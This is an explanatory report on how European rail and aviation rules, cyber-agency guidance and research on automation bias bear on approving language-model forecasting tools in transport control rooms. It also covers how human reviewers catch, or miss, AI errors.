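The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*, amended in 2015, applies to any technical or operational change to the railway system in an EU member state, and to any organisational change that could affect operations or maintenance. The proposer, the regulation's term for the company making the change, is typically a train company, an infrastructure manager or a maintenance organisation.

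Unless a national rule already defines significant changes, the company first asks whether the change affects safety. If it doesn't, the company can stop there and keep a record of its reasons. If it does, the company's experts judge how significant the change is, using six criteria:

- failure consequence, meaning the credible worst case if the system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it
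- novelty, both for the railway industry and for the company
- complexity
- monitoring, meaning any inability to watch the change throughout its life and intervene
- reversibility, meaning any inability to go back to the old system
- additionality, meaning the combined effect with recent safety-related changes that the company did not find significant.

The regulation sets no weights or threshold for these criteria. A significant change requires a full risk management process and an independent assessment. For any other change, the company only has to document why it judged the change not to be significant, although the European Commission says in the preamble that the company should still apply its own safety method.

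The independent assessor therefore becomes involved only after the company has judged the change significant. The company makes that judgement without needing any outsider to agree beforehand, even though it would have to pay for the full process. The national safety authority supervises how companies apply the regulation, and each company must summarise its decisions on significance in its annual safety report. These checks come later, when a tool may already have been in use for months.

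### A language model in the control room

Suppose a railway control room adds a language model that reads incident logs, weather data and train positions, and writes forecasts such as "the line will probably reopen by 16:00". Controllers use these forecasts to decide where to hold trains. The company's experts could argue that the tool meets each approval criterion or that it doesn't.

| Criterion | Case for "not significant" | Case for "significant" |
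|---|---|---|
| Failure consequence | Signalling still keeps trains apart | A full train waits between stations in a heatwave because of a wrong reopening time |
| Novelty | Controllers already use delay forecasts | This is the control room's first language model |
| Complexity | The tool is one more window on a screen | It combines three data feeds with a model the supplier can change |
| Monitoring | Controllers see every forecast | Nobody compares the forecasts with outcomes |
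| Reversibility | Staff can switch it off | After a year, staff may be out of practice at estimating without it |
| Additionality | It is a single tool | It is the third AI tool in two years, and the company found the others not significant |

The arguments in the middle column are mostly true, and a busy project team could write them down in good faith. The argument about failure consequence matters most, and it depends on where the company draws the boundary of the system. If the company defines the system as only the software, it can count the controller's review as a barrier, which makes the worst case look mild. If the system also includes the controller who acts on the forecast, then a controller following a wrong forecast is a failure of the system, and only signalling and other separate measures count as barriers. Under the regulation, a system definition covers human elements "where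 relevant", and they are plainly relevant here because a forecast has no effect until somebody reads it.

The tool could escape scrutiny even earlier if the company describes it as passenger information and finds that it has no effect on safety. That finding may be correct at first. If controllers later start using the same forecasts to decide where to hold trains, the company needs to assess that change in operation, even though the software is the same. A supplier update may also change the model without any change to the procedure, and unless the contract requires notice of updates, the company may not know that there is anything to assess.

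"Not significant" is a reasonable finding for a forecast shown only to passengers, but it is much harder to defend for one that influences where loaded trains stop or when staff go onto the track. The written finding should name the uses it covers, so that a later manager can tell when the tool is being used for something else.

### Hazards and ways of accepting risk

For a significant change, the company starts by defining the system, including its purpose, boundaries, interfaces, existing safety measures and assumptions. A competent team then identifies all reasonably foreseeable hazards. The European Commission defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an accident, so a wrong forecast is usually a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. For example, a wrong forecast could leave a crowded train standing without ventilation between stations, or a repair crew still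 on the track when trains start running earlier than the tool predicted.

The company enters every hazard in a hazard record, along with the related safety measures and the organisation responsible for controlling it. If a risk is so small that further measures would be unreasonable, the company need not analyse it further, but it must still record the hazard and justify the classification. For other hazards, the company can show in three ways that the risk is acceptable.

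The company can apply a code of practice, a written set of rules that controls the hazard. The code must be widely recognised in the railway industry, or the company has to justify it to the assessor. A company may struggle to find a recognised railway code for language-model forecasts, but the code only has to control the hazard, whatever the cause. For example, a rule that staff begin evacuating a stranded train after a fixed time, regardless of the forecast, would limit the harm from both a bad forecast and a controller's bad guess.

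The company can instead compare the tool with a reference system, a similar system with a proven safety record in similar conditions. In their survey, Li and colleagues found no documented case of a language model in sustained routine use in transport operations, so a suitable reference system would be hard to find in the published record. A conventional delay forecast has a much longer history, but a language model can make errors that it doesn't, such as inventing place names or leaving out a crash. The company would have to show that the new tool is at least as safe in the respects where the two differ.

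Finally, the company can estimate the risk explicitly, in numbers, in words or both. The regulation includes two numerical targets for technical system failures that could lead to a fatal accident without any additional failure. If the accident could kill multiple people, the company need not reduce the risk further once it shows that the failure occurs at most once in a billion operating hours. If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is once in 10 million operating hours, or about 1,140 years of continuous operation.

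A forecast that a controller reads will seldom cause an accident directly, so the company may use a weaker target for the software if it can show that safeguards outside it make up the difference. If the model makes one dangerous error a year, those safeguards would have to stop all but about one in 1,140 of the errors to meet the limit of once in 10 million hours. A company that relied on its controllers alone would need evidence that they catch more than 99.9% of dangerous errors.

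The estimate must also be robust, meaning that small changes in its assumptions must not lead to very different safety requirements. An argument that holds if controllers miss 1% of errors but not if they miss 3% would fail this test. A low average failure rate is not enough either, because a language model may make the same mistake whenever a certain kind of input appears, such as a log entry with an unusual abbreviation. Under the regulation, this is a systematic failure, which the company must control through recognised safety and quality processes.

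### The independent assessor and the supplier

An assessment body then examines how the company applied the process and whether the results are suitable. It may be an outside organisation or a unit of the same company, provided it is competent and independent. It can't dictate which of the three ways of accepting risk the company uses. The criteria for assessors don't mention machine learning, but they require all the competence relevant to the affected part of the railway. For this tool, that should include knowledge of how language models fail.

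The company decides how to act on the assessor's report, but it must document and justify any disagreement. It must also declare in writing that every hazard it identified is controlled to an acceptable level. The company therefore remains responsible despite the assessor's involvement.

The company must also manage risks that its suppliers and their subcontractors introduce, and it may use contracts to make them take part in its risk management process. This will be difficult if a small software firm builds the control-room tool on a language model rented from a large AI developer, because the developer is unlikely to send an engineer to a railway's hazard workshop. The railway would then have to test the model from the outside and add barriers against the risks it can't assess that way.

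### Changes to air traffic systems

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017) requires air traffic service providers in the EU to notify the regulator of any planned change, however minor, to their functional system, meaning the equipment, procedures and people that deliver the service. The regulator then decides whether to review the change.

The authority must review a change at least when the combination of two factors is significant: how severe the consequences could be, and how likely the safety argument is to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider. The safety argument for a provider's first language model would probably count as unfamiliar, so the decision to review would depend mainly on how severe the consequences could be. If the authority reviews the change, the provider can't put it into service until the authority approves the safety argument.

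The provider must do a safety assessment whether or not the authority reviews it. The assessment must use specific, verifiable safety criteria. Meeting them should make the changed system at least as safe as before, unless the provider can justify a reduction. The assessment must also cover planned degraded modes, which are the ways the system will run when part of it is unavailable. For example, if a thunderstorm forecasting tool loses its radar feed, it might go blank, keep showing the last forecast or continue with fewer inputs. The provider must decide how the tool will behave before controllers first use it.

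Organisations that support air traffic control, such as aviation weather offices, must instead show that their service will behave "only as specified in the specified context". This is hard to show for a language model, which may answer the same question differently each time. A narrow specification makes it easier. If the model may only restate figures from an approved forecast, and separate software blocks any other number, the weather office can test whether the service stays within that limit.

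A provider must also tell other service providers and, where feasible, airlines about a change that affects them. Providers that depend on the same assumptions have to agree on them. In doing so, they may discover that two organisations plan to use the same forecast and that each expects the other to check the weather.

The rail method lets experts concentrate on large changes, while the air traffic method produces more notifications about small ones. For AI-generated forecasts, the air traffic method seems safer, because a tool's importance can grow as staff come to rely on it, and the company's first assessment may soon be outdated. Neither method covers a tool that nobody has proposed, such as a chatbot that a controller uses on a personal phone to predict how long a storm will last. An operator therefore needs a list of approved tools and a clear rule on using anything else.

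### The European aviation regulator's framework

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing requirements specifically for AI. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels based on the relationship between the system and its user. The examples in the table are illustrative and do not come from EASA.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
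|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Stores trial forecasts for later research |
| 1 | Helps a person obtain information, analyse it or decide | Shows a storm forecast to a dispatcher |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Changes a route while a controller can intervene |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Reroutes delivery drones with nobody watching |

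Most operational forecasts that people read belong in Level 1 of EASA's framework, so the framework covers ordinary decision support. The draft guidelines on the AI Act would leave much of that support outside the high-risk class for infrastructure.

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for "AI trustworthiness", which EASA wrote in response to the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the requirements do not depend on a particular technology and address transparency, human oversight and safety throughout a system's life.

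Under EASA's framework, users need to know what the system is for, what its limits and assumptions are, and what its output means. The organisation also has to give them a workable role, with training, clear responsibility, suitable alerts and a way to override the system and recover. EASA adds that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. For example, a dispatcher might easily check one storm forecast on a quiet afternoon, but not 40 while a line of storms closes three airports.

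EASA also proposes a test for AI tools used by approved organisations, such as airlines and maintenance companies. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If staff act on unverified outputs in safety-related work, the tool needs qualification, to a stricter standard where the risk is higher. For example, a tool that predicts which aircraft parts will fail may not need qualification while engineers still inspect every part on schedule, but would need it once the airline stops inspecting parts that the tool rates as healthy.

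The test is harder to apply to forecasts of events nobody can inspect in advance. A dispatcher can check the inputs to a thunderstorm forecast and compare it with another forecast, but can't fully verify it until the storm arrives or fails to. On a strict reading, any such forecast that supports a safety decision would need qualification. A more practical reading would accept a separate forecast from an approved source as verification, as long as the two don't share data and weaknesses.

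This framework was still unfinished on 10 September 2026, when Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments on the proposal had closed in March and EASA had not finished responding to them. A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. EASA lists Regulation 2017/373 among the rules this work concerns, so the air traffic method may eventually gain provisions on AI.

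Separately, EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a new issue of its AI concept paper, which extends its technical guidance to Level 3. An airline choosing a forecasting tool now can find useful questions in this material, but it only has to obey the existing rules.

### Guidance from the cyber agencies

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives guidance on AI to organisations that run critical infrastructure. Its main authors were the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC). Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as traffic signals and the systems that control a tunnel's fans and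 pumps.

The agencies warn that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can hallucinate. The warning predates the language models of late 2026, but the agencies don't name an error rate below which it would no longer apply.

The guidance is voluntary and expressly imposes no requirements. Much of it concerns cybersecurity, but several recommendations apply directly to forecasts.

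CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to understand the states in which an AI system can fail to give reliable results, and to add those states to their safety and incident procedures. Operators should also know how many false alarms and misses to expect, and how the false alarms compare with the base rate of real events. Suppose 10 of 10,000 wheel bearings are about to fail, and a tool flags nine of them along with 1% of the healthy ones. It will raise about 109 alarms, of which nine are real. Checking every alarm may be worthwhile if each inspection takes ten minutes, but not if each takes a train out of service for a day.

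The agencies recommend logging inputs, outputs and times, and giving the AI its own identity in the log so investigators can tell whether a person or the software entered an estimate. The agencies also ask operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. Operators should seek contracts that let them control when AI features are switched on and require the vendor to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

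An example in the guidance shows how easily a team can overlook one of the two ways a failure forecast can be wrong. A fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk listed in its assessment is replacing equipment too early. The requirements include reliable detection, but the assessment doesn't describe what happens if the tool misses a failure. A railway that copied this assessment for wheel bearings would have to add the risk of missed failures, which are more dangerous than early replacements.

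### Whether the warning covers forecasts that only inform

Taken literally, the warning concerns AI that makes safety decisions, so it doesn't cover a forecast shown to a controller. The rest of the guidance mostly supports this reading. CISA and ASD's ACSC accept that AI may give recommendations to support operators' decisions, and they describe human involvement as a way to catch errors. They expect language models to be used mainly on business networks, possibly with data exported from the control systems. A language model that summarises exported data for a manager may not be part of an operational technology environment.

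The agencies object to hallucination because it would give operators incorrect information for their decisions, and the results could include unsafe operating conditions. This harm arises when the software only informs and a person decides. The agencies also warn that people who depend on AI may miss critical safety information whenever the AI misses it.

An operator can respect both points by asking what other evidence the controller has. Suppose a language model predicts that an underpass will stay dry, and the controller leaves the road open. If the controller also has a working water gauge and a camera, the forecast is one of several pieces of evidence. If the controller has nothing else, the forecast in effect determines the safety decision, even if the controller formally makes it. The warning doesn't explicitly forbid this arrangement, but its reasons fully apply, and an operator would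 be unwise to approve it.

An operator could write this distinction into the approval, allowing controllers to use the model's text to prepare pumps and crews but requiring an independent sensor reading before they keep a threatened road open. The other recommendations, such as logging and known failure states, are worth following in both cases, since the effort is small compared with the harm of an accident that nobody can reconstruct.

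### Drift and fallback thresholds

Approval rests on evidence from a particular period, which drift can make outdated. The European Commission's air traffic regulation makes monitoring part of the original assessment by requiring providers to specify in advance what they will measure to show that the changed system still meets its safety criteria. If the system underperforms, they must find the causes and either remove them or mitigate their effects. On the railway, the company running the system has to maintain the hazard record after the change goes live. Neither these rules nor the cyber agencies' guidance sets a numerical threshold at which an operator should stop trusting a forecast, so each operator has to choose its own.

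Suppose that in a trial, the control room's language model predicted the reopening time to within 15 minutes in 80% of disruptions, and the operator decides to investigate if that share falls to 70% or lower. If each check covers 20 disruptions, an unchanged tool would reach that threshold about one time in five by chance, and staff would soon ignore the alarm. If each check covers 100 disruptions, this would happen about one time in a hundred. But a control room with two disruptions a day needs 50 days to collect 100 cases, so this check can catch slow drift but not a sudden failure.

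To catch sudden failures, the operator needs triggers that don't depend on outcomes, such as a data feed that stops, a new model version, a new timetable or weather outside the range seen in the trial. The tool's own output can also provide a warning. CISA and ASD's ACSC give the example of a statistical check for unusual values in a maintenance tool's predictions. If a tool normally flags three to six bearings a day and suddenly flags none for a week, someone should check the sensors before assuming the bearings are sound.

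Maintenance forecasts are also hard to check once a workshop acts on them. If it replaces every bearing the tool flags, nobody learns which would have failed. The workshop can recover some of this information by examining the bearings it removes and recording their condition. It should also compare each unexpected failure with the tool's last forecast for that part, because a log of alarms does not include the failures the tool missed.

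A threshold is useful only if the operator has a fallback when it is crossed. A railway that replaces its old delay calculation with a machine-learning model could keep the old one running in the background. Staff could then check every day whether the new model is still better, and switch back within minutes if it isn't. Where the fallback is human judgement, staff need to keep practising it. The cyber agencies warn that reliance on AI can erode manual skills, and a control room could counter this by working one shift a month without the tool.

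The approval should also say who may suspend the tool and what must happen before it returns to service. If only the head of operations can suspend a forecast, it will stay on screen all night even when its predictions are bad. A night controller could be allowed to suspend it immediately, and a manager could then approve its return once someone has found the cause.

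## Whether human reviewers catch forecast errors

A night controller can suspend a bad forecast only after noticing that it is bad. Every human oversight duty depends on the ability to notice errors, whether the duty comes from the AI Act, an airline's dispatch rules or a railway's own approval procedure. Psychologists have tested this ability for decades, first with cockpit and air traffic automation and more recently with AI. People catch some machine errors but miss many, including some they would have avoided without the machine, and they also overrule good advice.

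### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (errors of omission). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on advanced AI, both kinds of error occurred in aviation and monitoring tasks with older, non-AI automation.

Complacency is a related problem, in which a person stops watching a machine closely because it has usually worked. A controller who hasn't looked at the underpass camera all night is complacent even if the flood forecast turns out to be right.

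If a flood tool predicts water in a dry underpass and the controller closes the road without looking at the camera, the controller makes an error of commission. An error of omission occurs when the tool gives no warning and the controller doesn't look at the camera, which shows rising water. The controller could have checked the wrong prediction because it was on the screen, but a missing warning gives no reason to check and leaves nothing for an override button to act on.

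Effort affects whether people correct an error they could have found. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions attributed to AI when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify. In a control room, operators may be able to accept a forecast with one click but have to open another system and type a reason to reject it.

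### Air traffic controllers with imperfect aids

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, studied a task close to forecasting. Controllers had to detect conflicts (aircraft on course to pass too close to each other), either manually or with automated support. They detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable support than manually, but their performance on this main task fell significantly when the support was imperfect.

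The controllers also felt more confident about managing without the automation when it was imperfect than when it was reliable. They seem to have noticed that it was less dependable, but this didn't prevent the decline. That is a reason not to rely on a general warning that a tool can be wrong.

Controllers tended to perform worse with support that missed conflicts than with support that raised false alarms. The difference was only marginal, so it is weak evidence, but it has a plausible explanation. A controller can check a false alarm by looking at the two aircraft flagged, whereas a missed conflict could involve any pair on the screen, and 20 aircraft make 190 pairs.

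### Doctors and erroneous AI advice

Many recent experiments with professionals come from medicine, where researchers can use cases with a known diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

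| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without AI advice, and wrong advice reduced it significantly.

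Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 participating doctors had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked on six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions given to one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group given error-free suggestions.

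Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much the course helped. It does show that doctors were still vulnerable to the model's errors after 20 hours of training when they could choose whether to consult it. The model's age matters little here, because the researchers planted the errors and measured how the doctors responded. A newer model would make fewer errors of its own, but its users might also check it less.

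Access to AI can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. Participants with access to the advice almost stopped answering "I don't know". When nothing depended on accuracy, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right on their own. They were also more confident. Paying for accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

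This finding matters in the first minutes of a disruption, when "we can't say yet" is often the best available forecast. A tool that always supplies a reopening time may lead the controller to announce one.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and use good advice too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. Those who had access to a language model but kept the final say had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those using conventional resources, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group.

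The effect of advice also depends on what the reviewer already knows. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain, and having the model reason longer did not restore it. A new controller may likewise have the most to gain from a forecasting tool and be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

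### When a reviewer improves on the machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

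On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance below that of the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as is usual with forecasts in control rooms.

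In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying birds in the same study, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are better at judging when to trust the AI.

Simple arithmetic gives another reason. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of wrong forecasts but also spoils 4% of right ones. If a tool makes 1,000 forecasts and 200 are wrong, the reviewer corrects 120 and spoils 32, so the number of errors falls from 200 to 112. If only 50 are wrong, the same reviewer corrects 30 and spoils 38, and the errors rise from 50 to 58. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

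share of wrong forecasts corrected × error rate > share of right forecasts spoiled × (1 − error rate).

Reviewers therefore have to become more selective as a tool improves if they are to remain useful. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. If the 30 corrected errors were missed floods and the 38 new ones were unnecessary road closures, most road authorities would want to keep the reviewer.

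Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, dispute the pessimistic reading of these results. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that people in the typical study worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten studies included conditions with that feedback, so participants in the others could not learn when to trust the AI.

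In the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, the human-AI combination scored 0.17 below the better of the two alone without feedback and 0.12 above it with feedback, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger where people also saw explanations, with scores of −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it, although the second figure rests on 24 results and could still be zero. Explanations may therefore help mainly people who can find out whether the AI's answers were right. This evidence is correlational because no study in the set varied feedback experimentally, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

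A person can also contribute by making a separate estimate instead of reviewing the machine's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, combining diagnoses from people and AI systems gave more accurate results than either group alone, because they made different errors. A control room could try this with reopening times. If a controller estimates 50 minutes before seeing the tool's forecast of 30, and the line reopens after 42, the average of 40 is closer than either estimate. Averaging helps little if both estimates rely on the same outdated message from the repair crew.

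### People who adjust statistical forecasts

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examines people who revise forecasts as part of their job, whom laboratory studies rarely test. It uses more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. Software produced a demand forecast for each product, which the companies' planners could then change. The study is therefore closely relevant to forecasts of passenger demand, but less so to forecasts of floods or equipment failures.

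In three of the four companies, the planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to improve it most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests the planners were too optimistic about sales.

The size of a change may matter because planners make large changes when they know something specific that the software doesn't, such as a forthcoming promotion, whereas with small changes they may only be reacting to random variation. A controller who adds ten minutes for a door fault is likewise using specific information, unlike a colleague who changes "+6" to "+7" because it feels right. The German railway taskforce also found that implausible real-time forecasts come mainly from manual entries, which is another reason not to assume that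 every correction is an improvement.

The direction of the bias may differ in transport, because a sales planner hopes for high demand, whereas a controller under pressure may hope for an early reopening. An operator can find out which way its controllers err by recording the original forecast, the adjusted one and the outcome. If the tool forecast that a line would reopen at 16:00, the controller changed this to 16:30 and the line reopened at 16:40, the adjustment reduced the error from 40 minutes to 10. After a few hundred cases, the operator could see which kinds of adjustment help and discourage the rest.

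### What carries over to transport staff

The medical percentages don't apply to forecast review, because the radiologists rated an image that already contained the answer, while a controller reviewing a forecast cannot yet see the outcome. The controller can check the inputs, compare the forecast with other sources and judge whether it is plausible. These checks can expose an invented station or a gauge that has stopped transmitting, but not a well-founded forecast that turns out wrong because a second train breaks down.

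Errors were also more common in the mammogram study, where 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. A mature delay model may make a serious error only once in several hundred forecasts. Attention tends to fall when errors are rare, so controllers might catch a smaller share than the radiologists did. But controllers can often check a forecast using cameras, telephones and colleagues, which participants in an experiment usually lack. The studies can't show which effect is larger in a particular control room.

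The general mechanisms are more likely to apply to transport. People defer more when checking is laborious, and they have nothing to question when a machine gives no warning. These tendencies appeared in different tasks, with both older automation and AI, and there is no obvious reason why rail or road staff would be an exception. The meta-analysis also applies in its broad form, because how much a reviewer helps will depend on whether that person has information the tool lacks.

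Transport staff get feedback on forecasts, but its speed and quality vary greatly. Berger and colleagues point out that people learn well from accurate, timely feedback and poorly from noisy or delayed feedback.

| Forecast | When staff learn the outcome | What can obscure the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Train arrives in ten minutes | Within minutes | Very little |
| Line reopens this evening | Within hours | The controller's shift may have ended |
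| 20% chance of a flood tonight | Next morning | One dry night says little about a 20% forecast |
| Ridership of a new line | After years | The planner may have left and the city may have changed |

A controller who sees hundreds of arrival forecasts a week could learn to recognise when the delay model fails, but might see only ten forecasts of a 20% flood risk in a year. Even if those forecasts are perfectly calibrated and the nights are independent, there is an 11% chance that no flood follows any of the ten. The controller might then conclude from a year's experience that the tool raises false alarms.

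Acting on a flood forecast can also hide whether it was correct. If staff run the pumps and the road stays dry, they may not know whether the pumps prevented a flood or none was coming. Similarly, a workshop that replaces every bearing a tool flags may not find out which ones would have failed. Experience alone won't teach staff when to trust such a tool, so the operator has to give them feedback another way, for example by replaying past storms with known outcomes.

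### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green uses evidence of this kind to argue against relying on human oversight. Green surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. Green also found that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of a human check legitimises faulty tools without correcting them and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

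In transport, the second flaw could begin with a purchasing decision. A road authority tests a flood tool and finds that it misses one flood in five. The tool would be unacceptable on its own, but the authority approves it after the project team adds that a controller will review every forecast. Nobody has measured how many of the missed floods the controller would notice, and these errors are the hardest to notice because the tool issues no warning. Relying on the controller also gives the authority a reason to stop improving the tool.

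Green would instead place the burden on the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and supply evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would review the justification before the agency could adopt the tool.

The evidence supports Green's first point only in part. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people did considerably better with AI than without it, so a controller with an imperfect tool may still outperform a controller with none. In addition, Green writes about government decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, where errors can stay hidden for years, whereas an arrival forecast that is always wrong at one junction will soon attract complaints. But the objection is strong wherever a safety argument counts reviewers as a barrier without evidence that they catch errors, because the meta-analysis gives no reason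 to assume that a person makes a tool safe.

### Conditions for effective oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts much of this criticism but still wants a human reviewer. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which offers no legal interpretation, rejects the assumption that oversight can make up for a defective system. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is in effect making the decisions. For the road authority, this would mean judging the flood tool by how it performs without the controller, and then adding oversight.

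The EDPS adopts four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. Most of the EDPS's practical advice concerns what the employer has to provide.

Time is the easiest of these factors to assess. A dispatcher who receives 40 forecasts an hour has at most 90 seconds for each. If an independent check takes four minutes, the dispatcher can complete at most 15 an hour, even with no other work. The employer then has to reduce the number of forecasts, add staff or decide which forecasts most need checking.

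Reviewers can have formal authority to change a decision but be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined their support. Advisers had the formal power to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The EDPS concludes that the advisers could not meaningfully intervene. A controller who expects a reprimand for every unnecessary road closure is similarly discouraged from using their authority to close roads.

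Targets also affect whether reviewers try to catch errors. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients based on automated data matching. Many employees processed notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Measuring control room staff only on punctuality gives them a reason to accept an optimistic forecast.

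The EDPS recommends training that includes examples of the system's failures, because research has found that direct experience of failures can reduce automation bias. For example, controllers might study ten past storms in which the flood tool was wrong, including several in which it gave no warning.

The EDPS is less consistent about explanations. It recommends that systems explain their decisions, but it also cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments, and simple explanations of wrong recommendations made them less accurate. Berger and colleagues' results could reconcile these positions, since an explanation may help only staff who later learn whether it was right.

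Its other suggestions include having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's, or having two people assess a case independently. Both take time, so they suit a decision about tomorrow's timetable better than one about a train due in three minutes.

Airport security already uses a stronger method called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. This keeps screeners alert when real threats are rare and gives them the prompt feedback that their ordinary work lacks.

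A control room could insert faulty forecasts in the same way, as long as software withdraws each one before it reaches passengers or changes anyone's plans. The method suits only errors that a reviewer could discover at the time, such as a forecast based on a two-hour-old gauge reading. A controller couldn't fairly be expected to reject a forecast that could be recognized as wrong only in hindsight.

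### Testing oversight by checklist or experiment

The AI Act doesn't say what share of errors human reviewers must catch, so an auditor has to decide what counts as evidence of effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches at opposite ends of a range.

An auditor using a checklist confirms that the reviewer has received suitable training and a warning about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. This check is cheap and easy to repeat. But every radiologist in the mammogram study could have received such a warning and still followed the wrong suggestions. Langer and colleagues caution that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, especially if the organisation justifies it afterwards as the best possible.

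In an experiment, reviewers oversee the system for a set period while researchers measure whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. This gives direct evidence, but it takes money and expertise, and the results from one workplace may not apply in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist and adding an experiment where the checklist gives no clear result.

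Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain why automation bias is hard to prove without experiments. A single bad decision isn't enough, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the AI. Recreating the situation after an accident would be slow and expensive, so they expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of review. For example, time stamps showing that a controller accepted 60 forecasts within two seconds each would suggest that no real review took place.

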